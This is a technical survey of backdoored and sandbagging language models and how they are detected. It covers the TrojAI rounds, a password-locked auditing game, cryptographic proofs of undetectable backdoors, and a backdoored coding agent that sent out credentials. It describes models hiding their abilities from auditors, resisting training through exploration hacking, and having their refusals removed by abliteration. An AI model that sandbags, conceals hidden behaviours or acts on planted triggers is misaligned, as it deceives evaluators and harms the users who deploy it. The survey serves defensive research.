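A 2024 contest asked entrants to find triggers in chat models that otherwise refused harmful requests. According to *Competition Report* (2024), the organizers poisoned five copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They released 42,000 training examples and 500 validation examples, and kept 2,300 for final scoring. Every model had a backdoor, so entrants could not wrongly flag a clean one. Entrants knew this, and they also knew that the trigger would make the model comply with harmful requests in general. They could also compare each model with the other four, which someone with a single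 suspicious model cannot do.

### Six years of TrojAI

TrojAI set the more realistic task of deciding whether a model had a backdoor. In each round, the organizers gave contracted research teams a set of models labeled as clean or backdoored. The teams built detectors and submitted them as sealed software, which NIST ran on hidden models without human help. Teams could submit about twice a day. The table shows selected rounds.

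| Round | Models given to entrants | Hidden test models | Best ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Review classifiers, March 2021 | 1,656 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 120 | 360 | 0.92 |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 144 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 12 | 1.00 |
| Language models, October 2024 | 11 | 136 | Below 0.6 |

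The figures for the first five rounds are the best results Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion. The last figure covers every detector submitted.

The early results depended on large training sets. One team's detector for image classifiers gained about 10% in accuracy for every tenfold increase in the number of example models. The organizers later released fewer examples to see whether detectors could work with less training data. Most teams adapted, but the detectors still tended to overfit to the details of each round.

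The perfect score in April 2024 was probably not luck. If half of the 12 test models had backdoors, random scores would rank them perfectly only once in 924 tries. But the backdoors were easy to find. The organizers had trained the models to give fixed responses to fixed phrases, and a model given only the first word of a phrase would often complete it. One model, for instance, would continue "mercury" with "laboratory thermometer".

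BAIT was one of the methods with a perfect score, and it repeated the result on a revised version of the round without any tuning. The next team's entry for that version arrived weeks later, which suggests how much work adapting a detector can take.

NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* describes the training set for the October round as instruction-tuned models, a known percentage of which had been poisoned with a known trigger. By then the organizers had developed a subtler backdoor. The trigger was still a fixed phrase, but the model answered the user's question correctly and then moved into an advertisement for a made-up product. It wrote a new advertisement to suit each question, so a method like BAIT had no fixed sentence to find. The teams scored below 0.6 on 136 test models, which is much firmer evidence than the perfect scores on 12 models.

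Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". Judging by the Microsoft scanner, published the following month, this seems too pessimistic for fixed triggers in fine-tuned models. However, the scanner has not had a blind test like NIST's, and its developers knew what kinds of backdoor to look for.

Contest rules may also have made detection look easier than it is. In the April 2024 round, the organizers used a backdoored language model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. They later took the four detectors that had scored perfectly and ran them on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. Performance varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. An earlier round on question-answering models showed a much smaller effect, with a median drop in ROC-AUC of less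 than 0.05. If the larger effect is typical of language models, an attacker could make a backdoor harder to detect by making it less reliable. Such a backdoor can also take fewer poisoned examples to plant.

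## An audit for hidden underperformance: 240 person-hours, five models

Besides extra, harmful actions, hidden behaviors include sandbagging, in which a model conceals its true ability during a test. Developers and governments test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, to decide which safeguards the models need, so a model that sandbagged on those tests could be released with too few.

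In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, the AI safety group FAR.AI and Anthropic published *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). It describes an "auditing game", a blind trial of detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. One team prepared five language models, two of which were designed to underperform. Another team spent 240 person-hours trying to identify those two, but misjudged three of the five models. However, a short round of training on one worked example restored the missing ability in both underperforming models.

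### Password-locked models

Researchers lack models known to sandbag on their own, so they build password-locked models, which underperform unless the prompt contains a set string or follows a set format. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) used them to study how well fine-tuning can bring out an ability that ordinary prompts do not reveal. The password lets researchers check that the ability is still there.

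A password lock is a backdoor with the roles reversed:

p(y | x) = p_strong(y | x) if the password appears in x, and p_weak(y | x) otherwise.

Someone testing a locked model therefore sees the planted behavior on every question, but cannot easily tell it from genuine weakness.

### The rules of the game

A red team prepared the models and a blue team audited them, each with three or four people. Each locked model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password than without it on at least one test. The clean models' scores had to stay within five points of those of the models they came from. The red team could give any model odd but harmless behaviors.

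The blue team received the models' weights and transcripts of five tests: reasoning, programming, graduate-level science, hacking puzzles and tic-tac-toe. It also had a small trusted model, Llama 3.1 8B, for comparison. The rules barred it from comparing the five models with one another or working out which public models they came from, so it had no clean original for any of them.

The blue team had 160 person-hours in the first phase, without being able to train the models, and another 80 in the second, when training was allowed. It did not learn its results between phases. To win, it had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for each of the two locked models and at 50% or less for each of the three clean ones, and support its accusations with clear evidence.

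| Model | Description | Blue team's estimate, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Locked on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Locked on hacking puzzles only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Clean, but overused double negatives and repeated answer options | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Clean, but occasionally switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Clean, a small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

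The team was right about one model in the first phase (Oak) and two in the second (Cedar and Maple). Calling all five clean would have been right about three. Still, five models are too few to show that the methods were worse than guessing, since coin flips would get one or none right about 19% of the time.

Taylor and colleagues also suspect that the blue team exaggerated its confidence to meet the winning thresholds, so the percentages may not reflect what the team believed. It gave both Maple and Oak an estimate of 49%, just under the limit, which counted as a success for one and a failure for the other.

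### Why clean models looked suspicious

Yew shows how strongly the blue team's expectations shaped the audit. The red team made Yew by adding 300 layers to Llama 3.1 8B that pass their input along unchanged, which raised the parameter count to 73 billion. Yew was therefore equivalent to the blue team's trusted model, but the team expected more from a model that large and found its failures suspicious. A direct comparison would have shown nearly identical outputs, but Taylor and colleagues point out that the blue team could also have read this as a sign that Yew was a strong model imitating a weak one.

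Odd habits caused other false alarms. One of the AI agents the team used to read transcripts reported "strong evidence of sandbagging" in Baobab, partly because it found Baobab's 49.9% accuracy on the science test suspiciously close to 50%.

The blue team relied most on changing the prompt. It tried 16 additional system prompts, including psalms and instructions to fail, reasoning that irrelevant text should not improve a clean model. But several clean models improved, and Cedar improved less than Yew. After the game, the researchers found no significant difference between the gains on tests where a model was locked and those where it was not. The gains were informative only when the researchers compared each model with the original it came from.

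Linear probes worked better. The team had trained these simple classifiers to distinguish honest from dishonest statements using a model's activations. Only Cedar scored consistently high across many tests. However, Baobab's double negatives also triggered the probes, and the probes failed a basic check on Oak, where scores did not rise when the team told the model to underperform. The team could not tell which scores to trust and largely ignored them.

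### Why the locked models looked clean

The red team trained Cedar and Oak to imitate Llama 3.1 8B whenever they were locked, so their mistakes resembled those of a real, weaker model. If the imitation were perfect, p_weak would equal the small model's distribution on every prompt without the password, and no number of test questions could distinguish the locked model from a genuinely weak one. Cedar's imitation was only partial. When locked, Cedar scored 75% on the reasoning test, compared with 61% for the small model and 90% for Cedar with its password. Even so, the blue team found nothing incriminating in Cedar's transcripts and concluded that only Cedar, of the five models, was fit to deploy.

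An earlier trial game suggests how much the red team's effort mattered. The red team had made only a token attempt to hide two locked models, and the three clean ones were unmodified public models. In 40 person-hours, the blue team classified four of the five correctly. It caught one locked model because its programming errors looked deliberate, such as loops that stopped one step early. The red team had trained that model on examples from a model told to make mistakes. The blue team missed the other locked model, which had been trained on the real errors of weaker models, as Cedar and Oak later were.

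Eight hours per model were enough to classify four out of five models when the red team barely tried, but 48 hours per model were enough for only two when it tried hard.

### One worked example

In the second phase, the blue team looked for questions that a suspect model kept getting wrong but Claude Opus 4, a stronger model, kept getting right. The team fine-tuned the model on one of Opus's answers, repeated up to 64 times, and kept the checkpoint that scored best on the whole test.

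The blue team had no time to train on hacking puzzles or tic-tac-toe, so the researchers added some of the table's results after the game. The last column shows results for Llama 3.3 70B, the model that both Cedar and Oak came from, after the same training.

| Model and test | Locked | With password | After one example | Original after one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, reasoning | 75% | 90% | 92% | 91% |
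| Cedar, programming | 44% | 48% | 53% | 50% |
| Cedar, science | 37% | 45% | 54% | 55% |
| Cedar, hacking | 31% | 58% | 59% | 63% |
| Cedar, tic-tac-toe | 59% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Oak, hacking | 28% | 41% | 64% | 63% |

On every test, the locked model ended within four points of a model that had never been locked. Choosing the best checkpoint slightly inflates all the trained scores, but it does so in both columns.

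One answer cannot teach a model science or hacking, so most of the improvement must come from ability the model already had. The training works because a locked model underperforms by default, and a correct answer without the password directly contradicts that planted behavior. The defender does not need to know the password, or even whether there is one. Clean fine-tuning does not contradict an ordinary backdoor in this way.

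### Why the improvement did not prove a lock

The same training also improved clean models. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, and the trusted small model gained 10 on reasoning. In tic-tac-toe, Baobab rose from 28% to 98% and Maple from 5% to 59%, both larger gains than Cedar's. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the example. Models often score below their ability for ordinary reasons, such as an unfamiliar format, so a large gain reveals unused ability but doesn't show whether anyone hid it.

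Outside tic-tac-toe, one example raised Cedar's scores by as much as 28 points and Oak's by as much as 36, while no clean model gained more than 10. In hindsight, flagging every model that gained at least 15 points would have won the game by classifying all five correctly.

But that cutoff was chosen with the answers already known, and the game left out two cases likely to cause false alarms. Training odd habits into Baobab and Maple had lowered their hacking scores by about 11 points. Clean models had to stay within five points of their originals, so the red team withdrew the hacking test for both. The published results do not show how much one example would have raised their scores, and the gains could have looked just like those from removing a lock.

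A developer who only wants to remove any lock does not need a cutoff, because they can train every model, suspected or not, on an example from each test. Unlike most backdoor removal, this carried little risk for clean models, which usually improved or stayed the same. The developer could also train a copy only to measure the model's ability and leave the original unchanged.

Detection would still be useful. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that sandbagging could be a sign of other deceptive behavior, which training on test questions would not address.

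### Where one example is not enough

The training has to cover the right task. Cedar was locked on most tests, and training it on an example from the science test also raised its hacking score by 17 points. Oak was locked only on hacking, and training it on examples from other tests barely changed its hacking score. The blue team trained Oak on reasoning and programming examples, saw no improvement on hacking, and cut its estimate from 93% to 49%, abandoning its only correct verdict from the first phase.

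The team also tried less closely related training, fine-tuning the models on about 4,000 examples of complying with harmful requests. This method had unlocked some models in earlier research, but here none improved and most scores fell.

A tester therefore needs at least one correct answer for every ability they want to measure. The blue team could get these from a stronger model, but the developer of the most capable model has no stronger one to use. For open-ended research, there may be no agreed correct answer.

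Reinforcement learning needs only a way to judge answers. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* found that it often recovers a locked ability, though less reliably than good demonstrations do. But it works by reinforcing successes, which a model might withhold. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes models trained to do this. They resisted reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks while performing normally on unrelated ones.

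Access is another obstacle. The AI Security Institute notes that outside testers often do not get permission to train the models they evaluate.

### What each team spent

The appendices list the data and computing that went into the five models.

| Model | Red team's training |
|---|---|
| Cedar | 78 million tokens in 1,200 steps |
| Oak | About 79,000 examples, 38 hours |
| Baobab | About 7,000 examples, three passes on six processors |
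| Maple | 200 steps |
| Yew | None |

By the estimate of six operations per parameter per token, locking Cedar took

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (78 × 10^6) ≈ 3.3 × 10^19 operations,

or about 23 processor-hours at the rate assumed earlier for retraining. Removing the lock took at most 64 passes over one answer. If that answer had 2,000 tokens, the model processed 128,000 tokens, about 600 times fewer than the red team used. Repeating this for five tests would still take less than 1% of the red team's training compute. Measuring the result takes more compute than the training does. Scoring six checkpoints on 100 questions, with answers of the same length, would take about three times as many operations as the 64 passes.

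In this audit, one example undid a substantial amount of training by the red team. With poisoned pretraining data, removal took more work than insertion, since the attacker wrote 250 documents and the defender had to retrain the whole model.

Detection used much more skilled labor. The 240 hours come to 48 per model, not counting the time the blue team spent preparing its methods before the game. At that rate, auditing a repository of 1,000 models would take 48,000 hours, or more than 25 person-years. Taylor and colleagues do not report the red team's hours, so the ratio of labor between the two teams is unknown.

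### How far the result extends

The two games covered ten models and one group of auditors, who could not repeat an audit once they knew the answers. Taylor and colleagues therefore offer no general detection rate. The two locked models in the final game also came from the same original model, and all the tests had clear right answers.

Password locks are also only a stand-in for other kinds of sandbagging. Taylor and Bloom, in *auditing games for sandbagging paper*, argue that locks may be unrealistically hard to detect. The red team trained the underperformance in directly, whereas a model that sandbagged for its own reasons might have to work out when and how to fail, and an auditor could read that reasoning. Taylor and Bloom add that locks may be unrealistically easy to remove, because a model with its own goal might adapt to resist the training. If so, one-example training may not work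 on the models that most worry evaluators.

### Follow-ups in 2026

Two later studies looked for other ways to expose or undo a lock. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, restored locked abilities without any training. They worked with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, locked by a prompt, by fine-tuning or by reinforcement learning. On 40 questions, they compared each model's average activations when it was locked and when it was not. The difference gives a direction v, scaled to length 1. They then changed the activations h at one layer to

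h' = h + (t − h · v) v,

where t is the average unlocked value along v. The edit resets that one component and leaves the rest alone. It has to come after the model has registered that it should underperform but before it settles on an answer. In 28 of 33 runs, the edit restored the ability, and the median run recovered 96% of the lost accuracy.

The edit failed at every layer on a more thorough lock, which changes the activations in many layers at once. To unlock that model, Tan and colleagues had to replay the activations that the password produces throughout the network. Both methods start from examples of the model in its unlocked state, and the blue team never had such examples.

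Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) re-examined Cedar and Oak in *Introspection Adapters*. They used hundreds of models with known behaviors to train a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. With the add-on, Cedar and Oak reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for similar models that did not sandbag. A single such report should therefore only about double the odds that a model is locked. The responses did not identify what either model was hiding.

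This test was not blind, and the comparison left out the three clean models that the blue team had misjudged. Those three came from other bases, and an add-on works only on models that share the base it was trained for. Once trained, though, an add-on takes very little work to apply to another model from the same base.

AI agents could reduce the labor further. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviors, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, and trained them not to confess. Planting each behavior took 6,000 conversations or 40,000 documents. An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then investigated each model, writing about 25,000 tokens before making ten guesses. It succeeded in 35.5% of audits when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with its best tool, which has the model continue many varied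 texts outside the usual chat format. Shenoy and colleagues report 59% with their add-on.

The best tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests only examined outputs, the approach that had failed on Cedar. Some of their hidden behaviors, like flattery, show up in ordinary conversation, while Cedar's only visible symptom was a believable lack of skill. The agent's task was also easier because every model had something to find and one correct guess in ten counted as success. The agent never had to decide whether a model was clean, while the human auditors misjudged all three clean models in their first 160 hours.

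## Mathematical proofs on undetectable and removable backdoors

Experiments alone cannot show whether some backdoor would defeat every detection method, because the auditors and scanners in these experiments might have done better with more time or better methods. Cryptographers have proved that such backdoors exist for some kinds of network, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they appear. Some of them have also proved that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor that nobody could detect. Most of the proofs concern models much simpler than a language model.

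### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the loan amount. It could then sell approvals to the bank's customers.

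This kind of backdoor consists of two algorithms. The first trains the model and produces a key. The second uses the key to turn any input x into a nearby input x′ that the model classifies the opposite way, so there is no single fixed trigger.

To define "undetectable", Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues compare the models that this training produces with those that honest training produces. The advantage of a test is

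| Pr(it flags a backdoored model) − Pr(it flags an honest model) |,

or the difference between its detection rate and its false-positive rate. A test that flags 30% of both kinds of model has no advantage. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that measures the size of the problem. "Negligible" means that the advantage shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power as n grows.

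The definition of undetectability has a black-box and a white-box version. In the black-box version, the test can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. In the white-box version, it can also use every weight and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that the white-box guarantee is strictly stronger, since anyone with the weights can also run every black-box test.

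### A digital signature as the trigger

In a digital signature scheme, the signer has a secret key and publishes a matching verification key. Anyone can use the verification key to check a signature, but producing a valid one without the secret key is infeasible, even for someone who has seen many signed messages.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues use digital signatures to backdoor any classifier. The attacker treats each input as a message m followed by some unimportant digits z, and adds a small circuit to the model that checks whether z is a valid signature of m. Ordinary inputs almost never pass the check. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker replaces z with a valid signature, and the circuit overrides the model's answer.

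Anyone who found an input on which the backdoored and original models disagreed would have forged a signature. The proof therefore assumes only that one-way functions exist, functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. Seeing other people's triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make a new one.

The resulting gap in computation between attacker and defender is far larger than any in the experiments. If forging a signature takes about 2^128 steps, a defender running a trillion steps per second would need about 10^19 years to find a trigger, while the attacker can sign an input in a fraction of a second.

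However, this backdoor is undetectable only to someone limited to querying the model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues do not try to hide the circuit from an inspector who reads the weights. The inspector still couldn't find a trigger, but might recognize the circuit and delete it.

Fine-tuning on clean data may not remove a backdoor either. The same paper proves that an attacker can rewrite any network, adding one layer and modestly increasing its size, so that its outputs stay the same but the gradient of every loss function is zero. Gradient descent then leaves the weights unchanged. A company that tried to fine-tune the model would easily notice this protection, though, because the model would never learn anything.

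### Tampering only with the random numbers

For white-box undetectability, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues turn to a simple type of network that uses random Fourier features. It classifies an input x by the sign of

Σ w_i × cos( 2π (g_i · x + b_i) ).

Honest training draws the vectors g_i and the numbers b_i at random, leaves them fixed, and learns only the weights w_i. The attacker trains the same way on the client's data but draws the g_i from a slightly different distribution, chosen so that each product g_i · k with a secret vector k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term in the weighted sum of cosines changes sign, which flips the decision.

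To detect the backdoor, an inspector would have to distinguish the attacker's vectors from ordinary random ones. This is at least as hard as finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices (regular grids of points). Cryptographers use the same kind of problem to build encryption meant to resist quantum computers. The paper gives a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron. That proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can find a small group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random graph.

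Even if a company proves that it ran the agreed training program on the agreed data, the client could still receive a backdoored model, because the company can plant the backdoor through its choice of the random numbers used in training. The client can prevent this by supplying those numbers or generating them jointly with the company. This protects a client who is only renting computing power, but not one who also relies on the company to decide how to train the model.

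The random-feature backdoor has two weaknesses. Anyone who sees the same input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to get k, then trigger the backdoor on any input. The backdoor also gives the attacker less power than it seems to. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the key can efficiently find changes to an input that work even better than the attacker's. The bank could not detect it, but its loan model would be just as easy to fool without the backdoor.

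Bogdanov and colleagues' construction gives the key holder a provable advantage. It applies to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input values into m, and whose later layers don't stretch or shrink distances too much. The key is a vector z such that x and x + z produce unusually similar outputs, which might let an attacker pass off one item as another. Honest networks also contain such pairs, but nobody without the key can find comparable ones efficiently. Even with unlimited computing power, a detector's advantage in telling backdoored networks from honest ones would be at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Reducing this bound to 1% would require the first layer to compress its input 10,000-fold, which few useful networks do.

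### Poisoned labels cannot carry a cryptographic secret

Each of these attackers either builds the network or controls its random numbers. Kaneko proves that an attacker who only supplies poisoned labels cannot get the same protection. If training on m labeled examples teaches a model to recognize the attacker's triggers, a defender with m labeled examples can run the same training and learn to recognize them too. If the triggers are too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's own training will fail.

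Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. The attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, and divided by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. In an easy version, only the number in one secret position counted. The attacker's models classified 86% to 94% of new lists correctly, and the defender's 85% to 93%. When all 16 weights were random, both sides' models were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorized most of their training examples without learning the rule.

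The proof assumes that the defender already has labeled examples of triggered inputs. Without them, a poisoned backdoor can still be very hard to find, but cryptography does not guarantee this difficulty as it does for a backdoor that uses a hidden signature.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents methods for removing undetectable backdoors. It compares them to washing one's hands, which removes germs without finding them first. The one-example training that unlocked sandbagging models also worked without detection, but it came with no guarantee. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that their methods work, using an idea from the 1980s called self-correction.

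Their introductory example is a program P that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, has P compute x + u and y − u, and then has P add the two results, which cancels out u. P gets all three answers right more than half the time, so repeating the process with new values of u and taking the most common result almost always gives the right sum, even though the user never learns which inputs P gets wrong.

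A similar method works for a model that predicts a number, if the true relationship is close to linear. Take the true function h(a, b) = 2a + 3b + 1. The defender wants its value at x* = (0.1, 0.2), which is 1.8, but the attacker has made the model return 9 there. Instead of asking the model about x*, the defender picks two random points on a line that starts at x*, say x = (0.3, 0.4) and x′ = (0.5, 0.6). The model f correctly returns 2.8 and 3.8. If r and r′ are the distances of x and x′ from x*, extending the line back to x* gives

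estimate = ( r′ × f(x) − r × f(x′) ) / ( r′ − r ).

Here r′ is twice r, so the estimate is 2 × 2.8 − 3.8 = 1.8. The defender repeats this with other lines and takes the median. If one of three lines passes through another corrupted point and the estimates are 1.8, 6.0 and 1.8, the median is still 1.8.

The method works because each point the defender queries, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over all possible inputs. An attacker who has corrupted 1% of the inputs therefore has only a 1% chance of spoiling any given query, wherever x* is. An earlier defense, randomized smoothing, averages the model's answers on inputs close to x*, so an attacker can defeat it by corrupting all of those inputs.

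The guarantee requires that the model be accurate on most inputs, that the true function be close to linear, and that the inputs be spread evenly over a known region. The defender can check the model's accuracy with a few labeled examples but must assume the true function's form, which the attacker cannot change. The defender does not need to see the weights or know how the attacker built the model.

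Accuracy is the main practical obstacle. If the model in the example had returned 2.81 and 3.79, each off by 0.01, the estimate would have been 1.83, off by 0.03. With n input variables, the error grows roughly in proportion to n, because random points in many dimensions tend to lie near the edge of the region, and so are far from x* compared with the distance between the points. To guarantee an answer within δ, the theorem requires the model to be within δ/(20n) of the truth on at least 99% of inputs. For 1,000 variables and δ = 1, the allowed error is 0.00005. The number of queries does not depend on n, whereas training a new linear model takes a number of examples proportional to n.

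Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend the method to polynomials of degree d in n variables, where errors can grow by a factor of about (nd²)^d. For a quadratic function of 1,000 variables, the factor is about 16 million, ignoring constants. They also show how to produce an entire clean model when the true function is close to certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees. The defender queries the suspect model to learn which combinations of inputs matter, then recalculates their weights from trusted data.

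Some assumption like this is unavoidable. The paper proves that if the true function could be anything, repairing a model through queries takes about as much data as training a new one.

### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task. Instead of judging a whole model, the defender looks at one input and decides whether it is the trigger. They define the task as a game:

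1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a normal function f from a known class. Outputs are 0 or 1.
2. A trigger x* is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to tell which.

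It is essential that the attacker chooses f before seeing x*. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on a single input and 0 everywhere else. An attacker who saw x* first could choose an f that outputs 1 at x* and an f* that outputs 1 at some other input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would receive such a function with an unrelated random input, and could only guess which function it was.

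With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of winning depends on the class's VC dimension, d. This measure of the class's complexity is the size of the largest set of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The best chance of winning the defender can guarantee is about 1 − c × d × ε for some constant c, and never less than one half. The defender therefore wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

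The defender labels about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the suspect function. A sample this small has at least an 80% chance of missing every input whose output the attacker changed. The defender uses the sample to predict the function's output on the input being checked, repeats this with new samples, and flags the input if most predictions disagree with the actual output.

This strategy can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defense exists whenever the class is efficiently learnable from examples. But for the class of all circuits of moderate size, no efficient defender can do meaningfully better than guessing, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites programs so that if two programs behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell their rewritten versions apart. The attacker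 can use such an obfuscator to hide the special case for x*.

Defense can also be easier than learning. For decision trees with random yes-or-no inputs, the defender only has to count the tests an input goes through before reaching a leaf, the endpoint that gives the tree's answer. One input in 2^k reaches a given leaf at depth k. If the backdoor changes the answer for at most one input in 2^40, the depths of the trigger x* in the normal and backdoored trees must add up to at least 40. If x* reaches a leaf before depth 20 in the normal tree, it must therefore go deeper than 20 in the backdoored one. In a normal tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches depth 20 or more at most 1,000/2^20 of the time, or about 0.1%. Flagging every input that goes that deep will catch nearly every trigger with few false alarms.

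In practice, attackers choose triggers that ordinary inputs almost never contain, so the assumption of a random trigger fails for most backdoors that researchers have planted. Christiano and colleagues see the same problem in the case that motivated their work, a model that learns to behave well in training and badly elsewhere. The condition that activates its bad behavior would come from the training process rather than a random draw.

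### How far the proofs reach

The signature backdoor applies to language models too, as long as the inspector can only send queries. White-box results are much harder to extend. The random-feature proof compares the attacker's vectors with a known random distribution, but nobody can write down the distribution of a trained model's weights.

Obfuscation offers one way around this. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a method by Kalavasis and colleagues that converts a network into a circuit, adds a cryptographic backdoor, and converts it back. The method covers language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues call it far from practical. They add that its guarantee holds only if honest models also contain obfuscated circuits, which ordinary models lack.

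In 2024, Draguns and colleagues compiled cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find an input that triggers the backdoor, even with access to the weights. However, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* notes that the construction is not fully white-box undetectable. An inspector might notice an odd structure in the weights without being able to activate it. Trigger inversion would fail, but removing the structure might still disable the backdoor.

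The result closest to white-box undetectability in ordinary trained networks is for image classifiers. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) add a faint pattern to a few columns of weights in a classifier's final layers and cover it with random noise. They prove that distinguishing the result from a clean model with the same kind of noise is at least as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of finding a few variables that share a hidden pattern in very noisy data. In three types of network trained on CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked 93.5% to 99.6% of the time. Neural Cleanse and two other detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 across nine combinations of network and dataset. Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor in some cases but not reliably.

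The proof does not cover every test a defender might run. Its clean models, like its backdoored ones, contain added noise, which ordinary published models do not. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector should accept these noisy clean models because they classify images just as the originals do. But a cautious repository could reject any model with unexplained noise in its weights, and the proof does not show that this noise is hard to detect. Anyone with a trusted original could also detect the change by comparing the published model with it. The backdoor also lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, enough in some cases for a buyer to notice.

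The assumptions behind the removal theorems fit language models even less well. Prompts are not evenly spread over a known region, no straight line of valid prompts connects one question to another, and no one knows a simple formula that correct answers approximately follow. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues leave open whether common real-world data has some other structure that would make self-correction possible, and whether access to the weights would help.

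## What the cost gap means for open release and model assurance

An attacker has to alter a model only once, and everyone who downloads it gets the backdoor. Suppose 2,000 organizations download such a model and each has an AI agent audit it for two hours, the limit in the Lazarus audits. Together they spend 4,000 hours checking the same file. A model hub such as Hugging Face could run the audit once and publish the result.

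However, the hub does not know which model to audit. Hugging Face listed about 3.27 million public models in November 2026, and auditing each for two hours would take 6.5 million hours. The hub could start with the most popular models, but an attacker's new upload would reach its first users before anyone had scanned it. The hub also pays for the scanning while its users suffer the harm, so it has less reason to pay than its users have collectively.

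### Copies of copies

Modified copies of official releases make scanning harder. Zeng and colleagues point out that the model inside an AI agent is often a copy that someone has fine-tuned, quantized or merged (combined with the weights of other models). According to *Watch the Weights* (2025), Hugging Face offered more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B and more than 1,000 of Qwen 2.5 7B by July 2025. A hash check against the official release can't verify these copies, because their makers changed the weights on purpose.

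A backdoor can enter at any step and pass to every later copy. Fine-tuning and quantization sometimes disable backdoors, but users can't count on that.

Thousands of these copies are "abliterated", which means someone has stripped out the model's tendency to refuse requests. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counts more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with the word in their names. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 in July 2026, based on tags that also include "uncensored" and "heretic". Hugging Face has removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, but banning abliterated models altogether would also affect safety researchers, who use some of them to test defenses.

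The simplest kind of abliteration changes the weights in a way that a defender could check. If r is the direction that carries refusals, scaled to length 1, each edited weight matrix becomes

W' = W − r (rᵀW).

Every column of the change, W' − W, is then a multiple of the same vector r. A hub with the original model could confirm this and treat any remaining difference beyond rounding error as unexplained. The check would be much less useful if the copy's maker had also fine-tuned it, and an attacker could fine-tune a copy to weaken the check.

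### What security companies spent

Security companies have shown that adding a backdoor to such a copy takes little data, time or money. In October 2026, ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* described a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 7.6 billion parameters. The company fine-tuned the model on 500 clean and 125 poisoned examples, which took about two and a half hours on one rented processor and cost about $8. All of its runs, including those on a smaller model, cost less than $50 in total.

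The company then ran the model inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where it sent the project's credentials to the testers as soon as the trigger phrase appeared. In a separate test, the model issued the planted command on all 50 triggered prompts and behaved correctly on all 50 clean ones. Fifty clean prompts can't rule out a false trigger rate as high as about 6%, so a real user might have noticed a false trigger. In the smaller model, which had an easier task, 15 poisoned examples out of 1,500 gave success rates of 75% to 98% over three runs.

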